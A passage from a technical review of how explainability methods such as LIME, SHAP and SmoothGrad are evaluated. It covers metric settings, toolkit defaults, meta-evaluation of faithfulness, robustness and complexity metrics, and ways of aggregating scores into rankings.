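Most methods have their own settings. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) used 50 noisy copies of each image for SmoothGrad, 50 steps along the path for Integrated Gradients, and 4,000 masks for RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records the class score each time. Fewer copies or masks would have made SmoothGrad and RISE noisier and therefore less robust.

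An evaluator who tunes a method's settings on a metric can no longer use that metric as an independent test. Sensitivity is especially easy to exploit, since enough smoothing makes almost any explanation constant. Klein and colleagues therefore tuned their methods by eye for each dataset. They then varied the settings of the five top-ranked methods and found that the rankings held up. Tuning by eye is also biased, because it favours maps that look right to a person, whether or not the model uses what they highlight.

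Tuning some methods more than others is probably a bigger danger, particularly in papers that introduce a new method and compare it with older ones left at their default settings. It is fairer to tune every method with the same number of trials, on inputs left out of the final comparison, and to publish the default results next to the tuned ones.

### Which inputs to explain

Every method should explain the same inputs, so the evaluator can compare scores input by input. A random sample from the test set represents typical use but may contain few examples of a rare class. Sithakoul and colleagues drew 1,000 cases per dataset by stratified sampling, which keeps the same mix as the full test set.

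The evaluator also has to decide whether to include wrong predictions. People often want an explanation because a prediction looks wrong, so it is better to include wrong predictions and report their results separately. Many studies leave them out, as Ghorbani and colleagues did in their attacks on saliency maps.

When a model's prediction is wrong, explaining the predicted class gives a different result from explaining the true class. If a network classifies a wolf as a dog, explaining "dog" shows what led to the mistake, while explaining "wolf" shows the evidence the network found for the right answer. Sithakoul and colleagues explain the predicted class, arguing that the true class is unknown in real use. They also tried averaging over all classes, but this took a lot of computation and gave inaccurate results. The code in Quantus' *Getting Started* tutorial explains the label from the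 dataset, whereas the code in its *Tutorial Handle Changes In Predictions* explains the model's prediction.

A model that has learned little raises a similar problem. Sithakoul and colleagues dropped ten regression datasets on which the models explained less than 30% of the variance, so that differences in model quality would not distort the comparison. Their results therefore apply to models that work reasonably well.

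### How many inputs and repeats

If a score varies between inputs with a standard deviation s, the average over n inputs has a 95% margin of error of roughly

margin = 1.96 × s / √n

For two methods tested on the same inputs, s should be the standard deviation of the difference between their scores, which is often smaller than that of either score. With s = 0.4, ten inputs give a margin of 0.25 and 62 give 0.1. A few extreme values, which are common with max-sensitivity, can make the true margin much wider.

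This margin covers only other inputs from the same dataset, explained for the same trained model. Even with a thousand more photographs, the evaluator would need more datasets to learn how the methods compare on X-rays, and more training runs to learn how they compare after retraining.

Sithakoul and colleagues repeated their procedure with five random seeds and reported the spread. On a dataset of diamond prices, the three methods they ran on XGBoost had sensitivities of 0.067, 0.068 and 0.068, with standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.003. These differences are too small to rank the methods, but a count of first places would still record a win for one of them. They acknowledge that scores can be close, and they also count first and second places combined. Treating gaps smaller than the spread as ties would be more direct.

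### What a comparison costs

Robustness takes up most of the computing time. The number of times the model has to run is

inputs × (changed versions + 1) × runs per explanation × repeats

With 2,000 images and ten changed versions of each, each method has to produce 22,000 explanations. With the settings Stassin and colleagues used, that means 1.1 million model runs for SmoothGrad and 88 million for RISE.

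Stassin and colleagues reported that computing average sensitivity with ten changed versions of each image took about 22 hours for Poly-CAM, a method that combines activation maps from several layers. They ran five jobs in parallel on a GTX 1080 Ti, an older consumer graphics card. If the run covered their 2,000 images, it produced about 1,000 explanations an hour. With 200 changed versions of each image, it would have taken nearly 17 days.

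Newer hardware shortens these times but leaves the ratios between methods the same. Evaluators usually save time by using fewer inputs or fewer changed versions. Calculating max-sensitivity and average sensitivity from the same set of changed explanations is a better way to save time, because it halves the work and guarantees that the maximum is never below the average.

### Settings that reverse a ranking

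The metrics also have settings, and published studies support many different choices. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) lists four settings for faithfulness tests: how many features to remove at each step, what to replace them with, how to turn the resulting curve into one number, and how to normalise the attributions. If each setting had three accepted values, an evaluator could choose among 81 versions of one test.

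Changing only the replacement was enough to reorder three methods on handwritten digits. Lower scores are better here:

| Method | Pixels replaced with uniform noise | Pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Plain gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP moved from last place to first. Wickstrøm and colleagues treat the choice as an attack that a dishonest evaluator could automate. To promote method m, the evaluator searches the accepted values of a setting for the one that maximises

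score of m − sum of the other methods' scores

with scores arranged so that higher is better. No single choice would look unusual to a reviewer. An honest evaluator who tries several settings and keeps the one with the "clearest" results may end up in the same place. Fixing the settings before seeing any ranking prevents this. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods across many settings instead of relying on one.

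The choice of replacement pixels affects some deletion tests less than others. Stassin and colleagues compared rankings of explanation methods using black, white and two kinds of random replacement pixels. Kendall's tau between the rankings from two replacements was sometimes below 0.2 for pixel flipping, but stayed above 0.85 for selectivity, which deletes whole patches.

### What the toolkits decide for their users

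Most evaluators use a software toolkit with many of these choices built in. The table gives Sithakoul and colleagues' 2024 count of the metrics in each toolkit. BEExAI is their own toolkit, Captum is an explanation library for the PyTorch framework, and *OpenXAI* is a benchmark with public leaderboards.

| Toolkit | Data types | Faithfulness metrics | Robustness metrics | Complexity metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
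| Quantus | Images, tables, time series | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| OpenXAI | Tables (first release) | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| BEExAI | Tables | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Captum | Images, tables, text | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only Quantus and BEExAI cover all three criteria. OpenXAI measures fairness instead of complexity. Pereira and colleagues counted nine faithfulness and four robustness metrics in Quantus, but such counts vary with the release and the counting method.

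Metrics with similar names can have very different defaults. The next table compares four functions that add random noise to the input and measure the change in the explanation. It draws on the Quantus documentation, the source code of Captum and BEExAI, and DEEL-AI's *Average Stability*, which documents a metric in another toolkit.

| Toolkit | Value reported | Size of the noise | Changed versions |
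|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | Maximum | 0.2 | 200 |
| Captum | Maximum | 0.02 | 10 |
| BEExAI | Maximum | 0.5 | 5 |
| DEEL-AI | Average | 0.1 | 20 |

Such differences can determine whether a test finds any instability. In the bank example, Ana's income-based amount was 20.0 and her savings-based amount was 20.1. Noise of up to 0.02 in each never reaches the kink where the gradient switches, so the gradient's sensitivity is zero. Noise of up to 0.5 crosses the kink in about 40% of draws. But in a column scaled from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.5 is half the range, which few people would call small.

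The functions also use different denominators. Captum divides the change by the length of the original explanation, which removes differences in scale between methods. BEExAI divides it by the length of the noise, as the Lipschitz estimate does, although max-sensitivity has no denominator in the paper it cites, by Yeh and colleagues. Its code also measures that length over the whole table instead of one row. For nine columns and noise of up to 0.5, the typical length is 0.87 for one row and 27 for 1,000 rows. Quadrupling the number of rows therefore halves every score, even though the explanations are no more stable. The ranking of the methods stays the same if they all explain the same rows, but scores from tables of different lengths are not comparable.

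Documentation is not always reliable about defaults. In Quantus, the function signature for max-sensitivity turns normalisation off by default, but the description lists it as on. For average sensitivity, the signature specifies uniform noise, but the description lists Gaussian noise. Both functions keep changed inputs even when the predicted class differs from the original, unless the user asks for an undefined score in such cases. Evaluators should set every value explicitly, even those that match the defaults.

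### A worked case: 32 tabular datasets

In a benchmark published in May 2026, Pereira and colleagues used 32 classification datasets from TabArena, a curated collection. The datasets had 748 to 76,000 rows and 4 to 1,776 features. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model on each dataset, using 80% of the rows for training and 30 rounds of automatic tuning per model. They generated the explanations with Captum and scored them with Quantus, both on an ordinary 14-core processor.

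The inputs came from those that all three models classified correctly and those that all three got wrong, with five per class from each group where that many existed. They were chosen once and used for every model, method and metric, so differences between methods cannot come from different inputs. This selection leaves out every input that some models classified correctly and others did not, and those disagreements may be where an explanation is most useful.

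Pereira and colleagues sorted their results by the models' F1 scores. The table shows the averages for correctly classified inputs in the 90–95% band. Their paper reverses the sign of the faithfulness estimate so that lower is always better, but in the table a higher value is better.

| Metric | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | 0.129 | 0.283 | 0.824 |
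| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.538 | 0.571 | 0.530 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.181 | 1.362 | 0.641 |
| Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.172 | 2.592 | 3.531 |
| Entropy (lower is simpler) | 3.572 | 3.815 | 2.066 |

#### A method and a metric that do the same thing

Feature ablation has by far the best faithfulness estimate here, often reaching 0.98 to 1.00 in individual results. Pereira and colleagues attribute this partly to the metric's similarity to the method. Like feature ablation, the faithfulness estimate perturbs features, then correlates the changes in output with the attribution.

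The loan model illustrates this overlap. Replacing each feature with its average gives contributions of −4, −8, −2 and −16. A metric that makes the same replacements produces the same four numbers, so the correlation is exactly 1. If the metric replaces the features with zero instead, the changes are +26, −20, +4 and −24, and the correlation falls to 0.76, even though the explanation and the model are the same.

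A comparison that includes a removal method needs at least one faithfulness metric that does not repeat the method's own calculation. Pereira and colleagues recommend selectivity for comparing feature ablation with the other two methods. Selectivity removes features cumulatively and uses only their order. Feature ablation is barely ahead of LIME on this metric.

#### Entropy and the width of the table

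Average entropy tends to be higher in the bands with better models, which may partly reflect the number of features in the datasets. Entropy had a correlation of 0.71 with that number, the strongest among the five metrics, and the maximum entropy rises from 1.39 for the narrowest dataset to 7.48 for the widest. Pereira and colleagues at first read the higher entropy as a sign that better models spread importance over more features.

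A single dataset with many features can dominate a band's average entropy. In the 75–80% band, LIME's entropy averages 4.43 and reaches 7.16, which requires at least 1,290 features. In the next band up, the average drops to 2.43. Comparisons of bands or models should not use raw entropies from datasets with different numbers of features.

Comparisons between methods are much more reliable because all three methods explained the same inputs. In all ten bands, feature ablation had the lowest average entropy and Kernel SHAP the highest, for both correct and wrong predictions.

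#### A maximum below the average

In the table, LIME's max-sensitivity is lower than its average sensitivity. This impossible result also appears in the 95–100% band discussed earlier and in two other places. Pereira and colleagues describe one process for both metrics, with noise bounds of 0.01 and 0.05. An unreported difference in the type of noise may explain the result, since Quantus lists different defaults for the two functions.

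This matters for the conclusion that LIME is the most robust of the three methods. LIME has the lowest max-sensitivity in every band and both groups, but on average sensitivity it beats feature ablation in only half of the 20 combinations. Explaining this difference requires the exact settings of both metrics.

#### Method settings that imitate stability

LIME's stability may also come from its settings. Pereira and colleagues tuned the models but gave each explanation method one fixed configuration. For LIME they used 200 altered copies and a kernel width w of 0.1. The width controls how quickly a copy's weight falls with its distance d from the original. With the common formula exp(−d²/2w²), a copy that differs by 0.1 in each of 25 features has a weight of about 0.000004. LIME then fits its linear model by ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, and copies with almost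 no weight do little to counteract this. The scores could therefore end up close to zero for every input, which would look stable without normalisation and would also explain the poor faithfulness. Pereira and colleagues warn that LIME seems unreliable with the kernel settings they tested. Running LIME again with several widths would show whether it keeps its lead in robustness.

The 200 copies are too few for Kernel SHAP in wide tables. A regression cannot uniquely determine 1,776 coefficients from 200 observations, so part of Kernel SHAP's high sensitivity may be sampling noise. Feature ablation has no sampling noise because it replaces each feature once.

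#### Results that mix the factors

Pereira and colleagues found only a weak link between F1 score and explanation quality, and suggest that dataset complexity matters more. These two effects can't be separated in their tables, because models in different F1 bands were mostly trained on different data. Each band also combines all three model families, which hides a likely difference in robustness between them. Small noise often leaves a tree's output unchanged but always changes a logistic regression's output slightly.

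The experiment was a full grid, so the scores for a better analysis should exist. One could compare the three models within each dataset, or train one type of model to several levels of accuracy on the same data. For LIME and Kernel SHAP, robustness and complexity differed little between correct and wrong predictions. In the 70–75% band, LIME's average sensitivity was 0.170 for correct predictions and 0.178 for wrong ones, while Kernel SHAP's was 1.110 and 1.117.

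### What a report must state

To repeat a comparison, another team needs the following:

- the code and the version of every library
- for each dataset, the split, the scaling, the treatment of categories and missing values, and the number of columns after these steps
- for each model, the architecture, the tuning procedure, the training seeds and the accuracy
- for each explanation method, all its settings, including the baseline value and the number of samples, and how the evaluators arrived at them
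- the rule and seed for selecting inputs, the number per class, the share of wrong predictions, and which class the explanations refer to
- any processing of the scores, such as normalising them, dropping negative values or merging columns
- for each robustness metric, the type and size of the noise, the number of changed versions, the distance measure, the denominator, and the treatment of changed predictions
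- for each faithfulness metric, the replacement values, the number of features removed per step, and the way the results become one score
- the number of repeats, with separate seeds for training, explaining and scoring
- the empty cells of the grid and the reason for each, including undefined scores
- the hardware and the running time
- the score in every cell, since averages over models or datasets cannot be taken apart again

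## Testing the metrics before trusting them

A metric returns a number even for a meaningless explanation, so a plausible result does not prove that it measures its criterion. The software may also contain a mistake, or the evaluator may confuse whether higher or lower scores are better. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* that without a correct explanation, there is no correct quality score to check a metric against. Researchers therefore test metrics on uninformative explanations, compare metrics of the same criterion with each other, and construct cases in which they know how the metric should behave.

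### Dummy explanations

Stassin and colleagues applied 14 metrics to nine explanation methods and three dummy methods. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, classified by two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and VGG-16), and 2,000 small CIFAR-10 images, classified by a ResNet-50. Six of the metrics measure faithfulness, three robustness and three complexity. The other two, the randomisation metrics, measure how much an explanation changes when the evaluator scrambles the model's weights or asks about a different class.

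None of the dummies uses the model. The random map gives every pixel a random score between 0 and 1. The edge filter highlights outlines in the image. The central blob is a bright spot in the middle, identical for every image. The table shows where Stassin and colleagues expected each dummy to rank.

| Dummy | Complexity | Robustness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | No clear expectation | Poor | Poor |
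| Edge filter | Depends on the image | Poor | Poor |
| Central blob | Poor | Best | Poor |

The complexity metrics passed, since the blob ranked poorly on every model and dataset. The test could have been stricter, because the random map's complexity is also predictable and should be very high. For scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the entropy is about ln d − 0.19, where d is the number of pixels. For a 224 × 224 image that is 10.6, close to the maximum of 10.8, and it hardly varies between draws. The Gini index is about 0.33.

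The blob ranked best on max-sensitivity and average sensitivity, as any constant explanation must, and the other two dummies ranked poorly, so both metrics work as intended here.

The local Lipschitz estimate ranked the edge filter among the best methods, which Stassin and colleagues consider inconsistent with the metric's purpose. They recommend one of the two sensitivity metrics instead. But a low Lipschitz value may be correct for an edge filter, because it calculates differences between neighbouring pixels and its output never jumps as a gradient does at a kink. The noise or the scaling of the explanations may also have differed between the metrics.

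No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three dummies poorly. Pixel flipping and selectivity, both deletion tests, gave the random map a good rank on ResNet-50. Another metric restores pixels in order of increasing importance and counts how often the class score rises. It ranked the blob best on one dataset and worst on another.

Some of these failures are less serious than others. The blob and the edge filter may highlight useful pixels by accident, because photographers tend to put their subject near the centre and outlines can help a network recognise an object. Neither reason explains the random map's success. One likely reason for that is that deletion produces unnatural images, a known weakness of these tests.

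The random map also did well on the randomisation metrics. These metrics give high scores to explanations that change when the model or the class changes, and a random map changes every time. So a dummy that is easy to detect on one criterion can get an excellent score on another.

### Agreement between metrics of one criterion

Stassin and colleagues also calculated Kendall's tau between the metrics, using each method's average score. They called two metrics potentially redundant if tau exceeded 0.9.

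| Pair of metrics | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and Gini index | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| The two randomisation metrics | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

No pair of faithfulness metrics was significantly correlated on all three combinations of model and dataset.

These values fit a calculation that includes the dummies. Nine methods and three dummies form 66 pairs. A tau of 0.97 means that two metrics order only one of those pairs differently, and a tau of 0.88 means that they order four differently.

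Including the dummies can inflate the correlation between two metrics. Suppose two metrics both put the three dummies last, in the same order, but agree on only half of the 36 pairs of real methods. Tau is then 0 for the real methods but 0.45 for all 12 entries. This effect cannot explain the high values in the table. Even if all four reversed pairs on CIFAR-10 were pairs of real methods, tau between the two sensitivity metrics would still be 0.78 for the real methods alone.

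#### A conflicting study of vision transformers

Stassin, Corduant and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They found minimal agreement within each criterion and argued that averaging the metrics of a criterion is unfounded. The designs were similar in many ways:

| | Study of convolutional networks | Study of a vision transformer |
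|---|---|---|
| Images | 2,000 from ImageNet, 2,000 from CIFAR-10 | The same 2,000 from ImageNet |
| Methods | 9 | 13, including several built for transformers |
| Dummies | 3 | 1 (random map) |
| Metrics | 14 | 14 |
| Closely agreeing pairs within a criterion | 2 | 1 |

The 14 metrics form 22 pairs within the four criteria, most of which disagreed in both studies. Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity agreed in both. The studies differ mainly on entropy and the Gini index, which were almost interchangeable on convolutional networks but not on the transformer.

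The models and methods may explain some of this. Entropy and the Gini index can disagree when explanations are close in complexity, and several transformer methods produce similar, patch-based maps. But the random map ranked as the simplest explanation on entropy, which is possible only if every other map was even flatter. This suggests a problem in the calculation. Stassin and colleagues had planned to investigate any case where the random map beat a real method, because the metric's code might contain an error. Instead, they concluded that comparing a random map with other methods on complexity has little meaning.

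The paper's description of the metric suggests a possible cause. Its formula applies entropy directly to scores between 0 and 1, and the text describes scores near 0.5 as the most complex. Bhatt and colleagues' definition first converts the scores into shares of the total. Without that step, a map with a score of 1 for every pixel has an entropy of 0 and appears perfectly simple, although its importance is spread as widely as possible. If the software followed the printed formula, the conflict with the Gini index is weak evidence about transformers. Within several methods, including the gradient and class activation methods, the two metrics did agree from image to image.

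It also matters whether a high or low score counts as better. In the vision-transformer study, a higher pixel-flipping score counts as more faithful. But the score is the area under the curve of class scores as the most important pixels are removed, so a faithful explanation should make it small, and Hedström and colleagues treat lower values as better. The random map scored poorly on every faithfulness metric in the transformer study. If lower pixel-flipping scores had counted as better, the random map would have done well on that metric, as it did on ResNet-50. Reversing one metric also creates false disagreement with the others.

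The third complexity metric, a threshold count, failed more obviously. SmoothGrad ranked first with an average of zero because none of its scores reached the threshold.

#### Why agreement does not prove validity

Two metrics can agree because they share a weakness. Neither entropy nor the Gini index depends on where the pixels lie, so their agreement does not show whether a compact region should count as simple. Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity both rank the central blob first, although the blob does not use the model. When two metrics are highly correlated, the second adds little information, and including both in an average counts the same property twice.

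Metrics may disagree because of an error or because they measure different aspects of a criterion, as the groups of robustness metrics in LATEC do.

Even a metric that separates methods clearly may not be valid. In the vision-transformer study's comparison of RISE with a transformer method, the same method scored better on the Gini index in up to 98% of images. On a faithfulness metric, the same one of two other explanations scored better in at most 54% of images, but a small difference is expected there because the explanations came from two versions of one method. The Gini index would also separate a random map from a fixed explanation that puts all the importance on one pixel, though neither is useful.

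### MetaQuantus: small changes and disruptive ones

Hedström and colleagues developed MetaQuantus, a framework that tests metrics by changing the input or the model, because they can verify the effect of such a change on the prediction. A minor change leaves the predicted class the same, so it should barely affect a metric's scores. A disruptive change alters the predicted class, and the scores should then get worse. The test has five steps:

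1. Score several explanation methods on a set of images.
2. Add noise of up to 0.001 to every pixel, or multiply every weight in the network by a random factor very close to 1. Explain and score again, and repeat this five times.
3. Do the same with disruptive changes, such as noise between 0 and 1, or factors that vary widely around 1.
4. Calculate two numbers for the minor changes. One is the p-value of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the scores shifted consistently in one direction. The other is the share of cases in which a method kept its rank.
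5. Calculate two numbers for the disruptive changes: 1 minus the p-value, and the share of cases in which the score got worse. The overall result is the average of all four numbers.

The tests covered ten metrics on four image datasets. The table shows the ImageNet results for complexity and robustness, based on three explanation methods. The overall result is the average for the input and weight tests.

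| Metric | Overall result | Same rank after minor noise in the input | Worse score after disrupting the input | Worse score after disrupting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.636 | 87% | 65% | 40% |
| Entropy | 0.562 | 100% | 23% | 12% |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.610 | 94% | 45% | 2% |
| Lipschitz estimate | 0.615 | 92% | 43% | 50% |

Hedström and colleagues checked the framework with an invented metric that always returns the same scores. It gets full marks for the minor changes and none for the disruptive ones, so its average of 0.5 is a reference point for the overall results. Entropy scores only slightly higher on ImageNet and even closer to 0.5, at 0.521, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The Lipschitz estimate scored highest of the four on MNIST, at 0.741. Complexity metrics had the lowest results of the five categories tested, and robustness metrics were among the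 highest.

These results don't justify dropping entropy, because the disruptive test assumes that explanations of a scrambled network should score worse, which the definition of complexity does not imply. A scrambled network can produce a very simple explanation, and entropy should then be low. The same problem affects the robustness metrics, since a scrambled network may also be less sensitive to its input. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not always hold.

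The p-value for minor changes is also hard to interpret. If a change has no real effect on a metric that uses random sampling, p-values average about 0.5, so even an ideal metric of this kind cannot reach 1. If a metric doesn't use random sampling, its scores may all shift by a tiny amount in the same direction, which gives a p-value near 0. This probably happened to entropy on MNIST, where its p-value averaged 0.009 under minor noise although every method kept its rank.

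The share of unchanged ranks is more useful for comparing explanation methods. It was high for all four metrics in the table, but only 34% for faithfulness correlation, Bhatt and colleagues' metric based on random sets of features. With three methods, random ranks would match 33% of the time. On MNIST, with six methods, the share was 19%, and chance would give 17%. This metric's ranking for a single image is therefore close to random, although an average over many images can still be stable.

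The Gini index also did better than entropy as a complexity metric on other architectures, a ResNet-18 and two vision transformers. Hedström and colleagues also used the framework to choose among 12 settings for faithfulness correlation. The settings performed similarly, but the approach lets an evaluator choose settings without seeing which explanation method scores best.

MetaQuantus tests reliability, which is whether a metric behaves consistently. Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric is not necessarily valid. In their tests, metrics for the same criterion tended to have similar strengths and weaknesses, but metrics that share a flaw could also show this pattern.

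### Tests with a known answer

Some scores can be worked out in advance. Two equal shares must have an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. For robustness, the loan model's exact Lipschitz value is its largest absolute weight, 8, because each contribution relative to the average changes by the feature's weight times the change in the feature. The ratio reaches 8 when only the number of missed payments changes, but is only 4.04 when all four features change by the same amount. Running the metric on this model shows how close its random sampling gets to the true maximum.

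Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, tested max-sensitivity and average sensitivity in two situations where they believed they knew the answer. They used a synthetic dataset with 50,000 training images and 2,000 validation images, showing simple shapes on textured backgrounds. The value to predict depends only on the shapes:

target = 0.55 sin(πg₁/2) + 0.27 sin(πg₂/2) + 0.18 sin(πg₃/2)

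Each g is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how often one shape appears, so the researchers know which parts of the image should matter and by how much.

However, Hedström and colleagues note that a model may solve a synthetic task in a way its designers did not intend. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoided this problem by using a decision tree, whose decisions they could trace exactly. The tree predicted the target well, with an average error of 0.033, but its explanations highlighted scattered pixels across the whole image. A test based on whether explanations highlight the shapes would have scored these accurate explanations as wrong.

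#### Exact explanations

In the first test, each explanation listed the pixels the tree had used for its prediction, weighted by how much each helped separate the training images. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues expected exact explanations to be perfectly stable, and both metrics gave 0.000.

This is a weak test, because broken software that always returned zero would also pass, and because an exact explanation does not have to be stable, as the bank example showed. A decision tree can switch to another branch after a small change to the input, which changes its exact explanation. The result of zero suggests that the changes in this test were too small to alter the explanations.

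#### Random explanations

In the second test, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues replaced the explanations and the predictions with random numbers. They expected a value of 1 for complete instability, but max-sensitivity was 0.011 and average sensitivity 0.010. They concluded that both metrics are unreliable.

But these metrics have no fixed upper limit, as Pereira and colleagues note, so a value of 1 does not mean complete instability. The small values may reflect the scale of the images. The formula for max-sensitivity in Hedström and colleagues divides the change in the explanation by the length of the input vector. Two random maps of d pixels, drawn as in this test, are about √(2d) apart. An image with brightness values from 0 to 255 and a typical value of 130 has a length of 130√d. Dividing the distance by this length gives about 0.011, the value in the test. If the software used this formula,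 the value was small because of the image scale, even though the random explanations were as unstable as they could be.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues offer another explanation, that the metrics count only changed inputs whose predictions stay close to the original prediction. This restriction would not make the distances smaller, because the random explanations were unrelated to the predictions.

Comparing ranks avoids the problem of scale. The random map ranked poorly on both sensitivity metrics in the study of convolutional networks and last on all three robustness metrics in the vision-transformer study. These results are better evidence about the two metrics than a single value of 0.011 with nothing to compare it to.

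### Newer data types

Most tests of metrics have used images, and their results may not carry over to tables. On photographs, max-sensitivity and average sensitivity were nearly redundant. In Pereira and colleagues' 2026 benchmark on tables, however, feature ablation beat Kernel SHAP on average sensitivity but lost to it on max-sensitivity. Stassin and colleagues explain that the two metrics agree when all the changed inputs have similar effects. Similar effects are plausible for noise spread over thousands of pixels, but in a table a single unusual change can dominate the maximum.

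*DocXEval* reports both metrics for models that process documents and adds noise separately to each kind of input. Reporting both makes sense until someone measures how closely they agree on documents.

Applying software designed for images to tabular data creates a further risk. The selectivity metric in Quantus expects an image, so Pereira and colleagues reshaped each row of a table to make the software treat its columns as pixels. Testing the metric on a model with known weights could show whether it still removes the right features in the right order. In their sensitivity results, Kernel SHAP's average is high compared with LIME's, but determining whether it is close to complete instability would require testing a random dummy explanation with the same settings.

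Researchers have not agreed on a procedure for testing the metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics they reviewed into 41 groups by function, which helps evaluators avoid choosing the same metric twice under different names. They also found that the field still lacks standard protocols and agreement on which metrics are appropriate.

### Keeping or dropping a metric

An evaluator can test the candidates on a small set of inputs that the final comparison will not use.

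1. Run the code on a few explanations whose scores are easy to calculate by hand. Check the direction of the score as well as its value.
2. Write down where a random explanation and a fixed one should rank, then test both on every model and dataset in the comparison. If a result is unexpected, look for an error in the code, the settings or the expectation. Drop the metric if the problem remains.
3. Repeat the scoring with new random draws and barely changed inputs. If the average ranking of the methods shifts, increase the number of samples or inputs. Drop the metric if this doesn't help.
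4. Calculate rank correlations between the remaining metrics of each criterion, leaving out the dummies. If tau is above 0.9 on every model and dataset, keep one metric of the pair.
5. If two metrics disagree, find out why. Keep both if they measure different aspects of the criterion, and report them separately.
6. Publish the list of dropped metrics with the reason for each, so that readers can see that the choice did not depend on which explanation method won.

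## Turning scores into a ranking

Which method ranks first can depend on how the evaluator combines the scores from the metrics that pass their tests. Suppose methods P and Q have these scores on three metrics, where lower is better.

| Method | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Mean score | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |

Q wins on the mean score and P wins on the mean rank.

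### What each summary keeps and discards

The mean score reflects the size of every gap, so P's bad result on the third metric counts in full. But it assumes that a one-point difference matters equally on every metric. If the third metric used a unit ten times as large, its scores would be 1 and 0.2, and P would win with a mean of 1 against 1.4. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, objects to averaging accuracy over datasets for the same reason, and adds that a single total failure can outweigh fair results everywhere else.

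The mean rank does not depend on units, but it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. P would keep its lead even if its third score were 1,000. A method's rank also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Adding R, with scores (3, 3, 5), and S, with scores (4, 4, 6), both worse than Q on every metric, changes P's ranks to 1, 1 and 4 and leaves Q's at 2, 2 and 1. Q now has the better mean rank, although the scores of P and Q have not changed.

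Standardising each metric's scores before averaging them removes the units and keeps the relative gaps between methods, but one extreme method can leave the others' scores very close together. With only two methods, standardising gives the same winner as ranking, because their standardised scores differ by the same amount on every metric.

### How LATEC builds its rankings

LATEC tests 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics on images, volumes (3D scans) and point clouds (sets of points that describe an object's surface). It uses three datasets for each data type, and two convolutional networks and one transformer for each dataset. Some methods cannot run in all of these settings.

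| Data type | Datasets | Methods per convolutional network | Methods per transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Everyday photographs, retina scans, satellite images | 14 | 17 |
| Volumes | Adrenal glands, organs, blood vessels | 14 | 17 |
| Point clouds | Faces and two collections of objects | 11 | 14 |

One image dataset therefore has 14 + 14 + 17 = 45 pairs of a method and a model. The nine datasets have 378 such pairs, and combining each pair with each of the 20 metrics gives 7,560 combinations. Klein and colleagues scored each combination on 50 inputs, the same ones for every method.

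Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, including deletion, insertion, pixel flipping and ROAD. ROAD fills removed pixels with noisy estimates based on their surroundings to keep the images more natural. Earlier sections describe the six robustness metrics and three complexity metrics.

The ranking for one data type takes six steps:

1. Score every method on the 50 inputs of each dataset.
2. Standardise the scores within each metric and dataset.
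3. Take the median over the inputs for each combination of dataset and model.
4. Average these medians over the datasets and models.
5. Rank the methods on each metric.
6. For each criterion, report the mean, the median and the standard deviation of a method's ranks.

The median in step 3 protects the result from a few extreme scores, which are common with max-sensitivity. But it also means that a method that fails badly on 20 of the 50 inputs can have the same median as one that never fails.

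Steps 4 and 5 preserve the size of the gaps between cases but not between metrics. If P and Q's three columns were three datasets for one metric, already on a common scale, following the steps in this order would favour Q, while ranking within each dataset first would favour P. *VARSHAP* (2025), which introduces a variance-based alternative to SHAP, uses a similar scheme and ranks methods by their median score on each metric.

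Averaging is less fair when some methods have missing cases. The attention methods have results only for transformers, so their averages cover three image cases, while the other methods' averages cover nine. Attention rollout ranks fifth for robustness on images in the combined table but only about tenth when the comparison is limited to transformers.

### Whether the metrics agree more than chance

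A mean rank is informative only if the metrics behind it roughly agree. Klein and colleagues checked this with Levene's test, which compares variances. If a method's ranks were random among 17 positions, they would have a variance of (17² − 1)/12 = 24, or a standard deviation of 4.9. For each combination of method, dataset, model and criterion, they tested whether the actual variance was significantly lower than this, at a significance level of 0.1.

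On images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of DeepLIFT that approximates Shapley values. The metrics mostly agree that Kernel SHAP does badly, so high agreement doesn't mean a method is good. They agreed in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM, a class activation method that works without gradients.

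That figure probably overstates the agreement. About 10% of tests would pass by chance at this significance level. The figure is also an average weighted by the number of metrics, and 15% of the weight comes from the three complexity metrics, which hardly ever disagree. If the complexity metrics passed in every case, faithfulness and robustness together passed in only 14%, barely more than chance. But the test has little power with six or 11 ranks, so failing it does not prove that the ranks are random.

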